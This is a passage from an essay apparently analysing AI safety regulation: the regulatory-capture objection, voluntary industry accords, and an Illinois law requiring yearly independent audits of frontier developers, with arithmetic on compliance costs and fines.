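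The main objection is "regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of these rules, especially when each sells a single family of models, but that businesses with many small custom models can't. The arithmetic supports part of this, since a $5 million compliance programme costs 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. The objection has less force for checks whose cost grows with use, such as a model review at $0.05 per code change, because companies of any size pay the same amount per change.

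A law can also exempt small companies, and Amodei's proposals concern frontier developers. An exemption has a drawback, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter. A company just above the threshold would still face a heavier burden than a much larger one. Karpf raises a different concern, that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and the industry shouldn't regulate itself. This is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but it doesn't refute the case for having them, which depends on who bears the harm.

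Sacks would leave safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. That would work well if developers bore most of the harm they caused, but badly if they bore only a tenth of it. Companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 to police themselves, but an unenforced promise does little to stop a rival from breaking it. Congress had passed no new law by early December. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as chilly, although OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits of their own on the same day.

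Illinois has gone further than Congress, with a law signed in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York require no such audits, and that the Illinois law sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. The audits apply to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Sacks's worry about small companies therefore largely doesn't apply to this law.

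But the auditors will test whether a company follows its own published safety framework (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). A company whose framework promises little checking can pass the audit by doing little. The law may even give companies a reason to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

The penalties are also modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Suppose the team in the example had promised to use the looser setting. Breaking that promise would save about $750,000 a year, so a $1 million fine would deter the team if it were certain to be imposed, but not if the chance were 50%. Human review of everything costs about $20 million more a year than the looser setting, which is far more than any fine under this law. The published reports could have more effect than the fines, because they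 would give customers evidence about checks that customers can't observe. To provide that evidence, the frameworks would have to include commitments an auditor can measure, such as how often experts re-examine outputs that the cheap check has passed.
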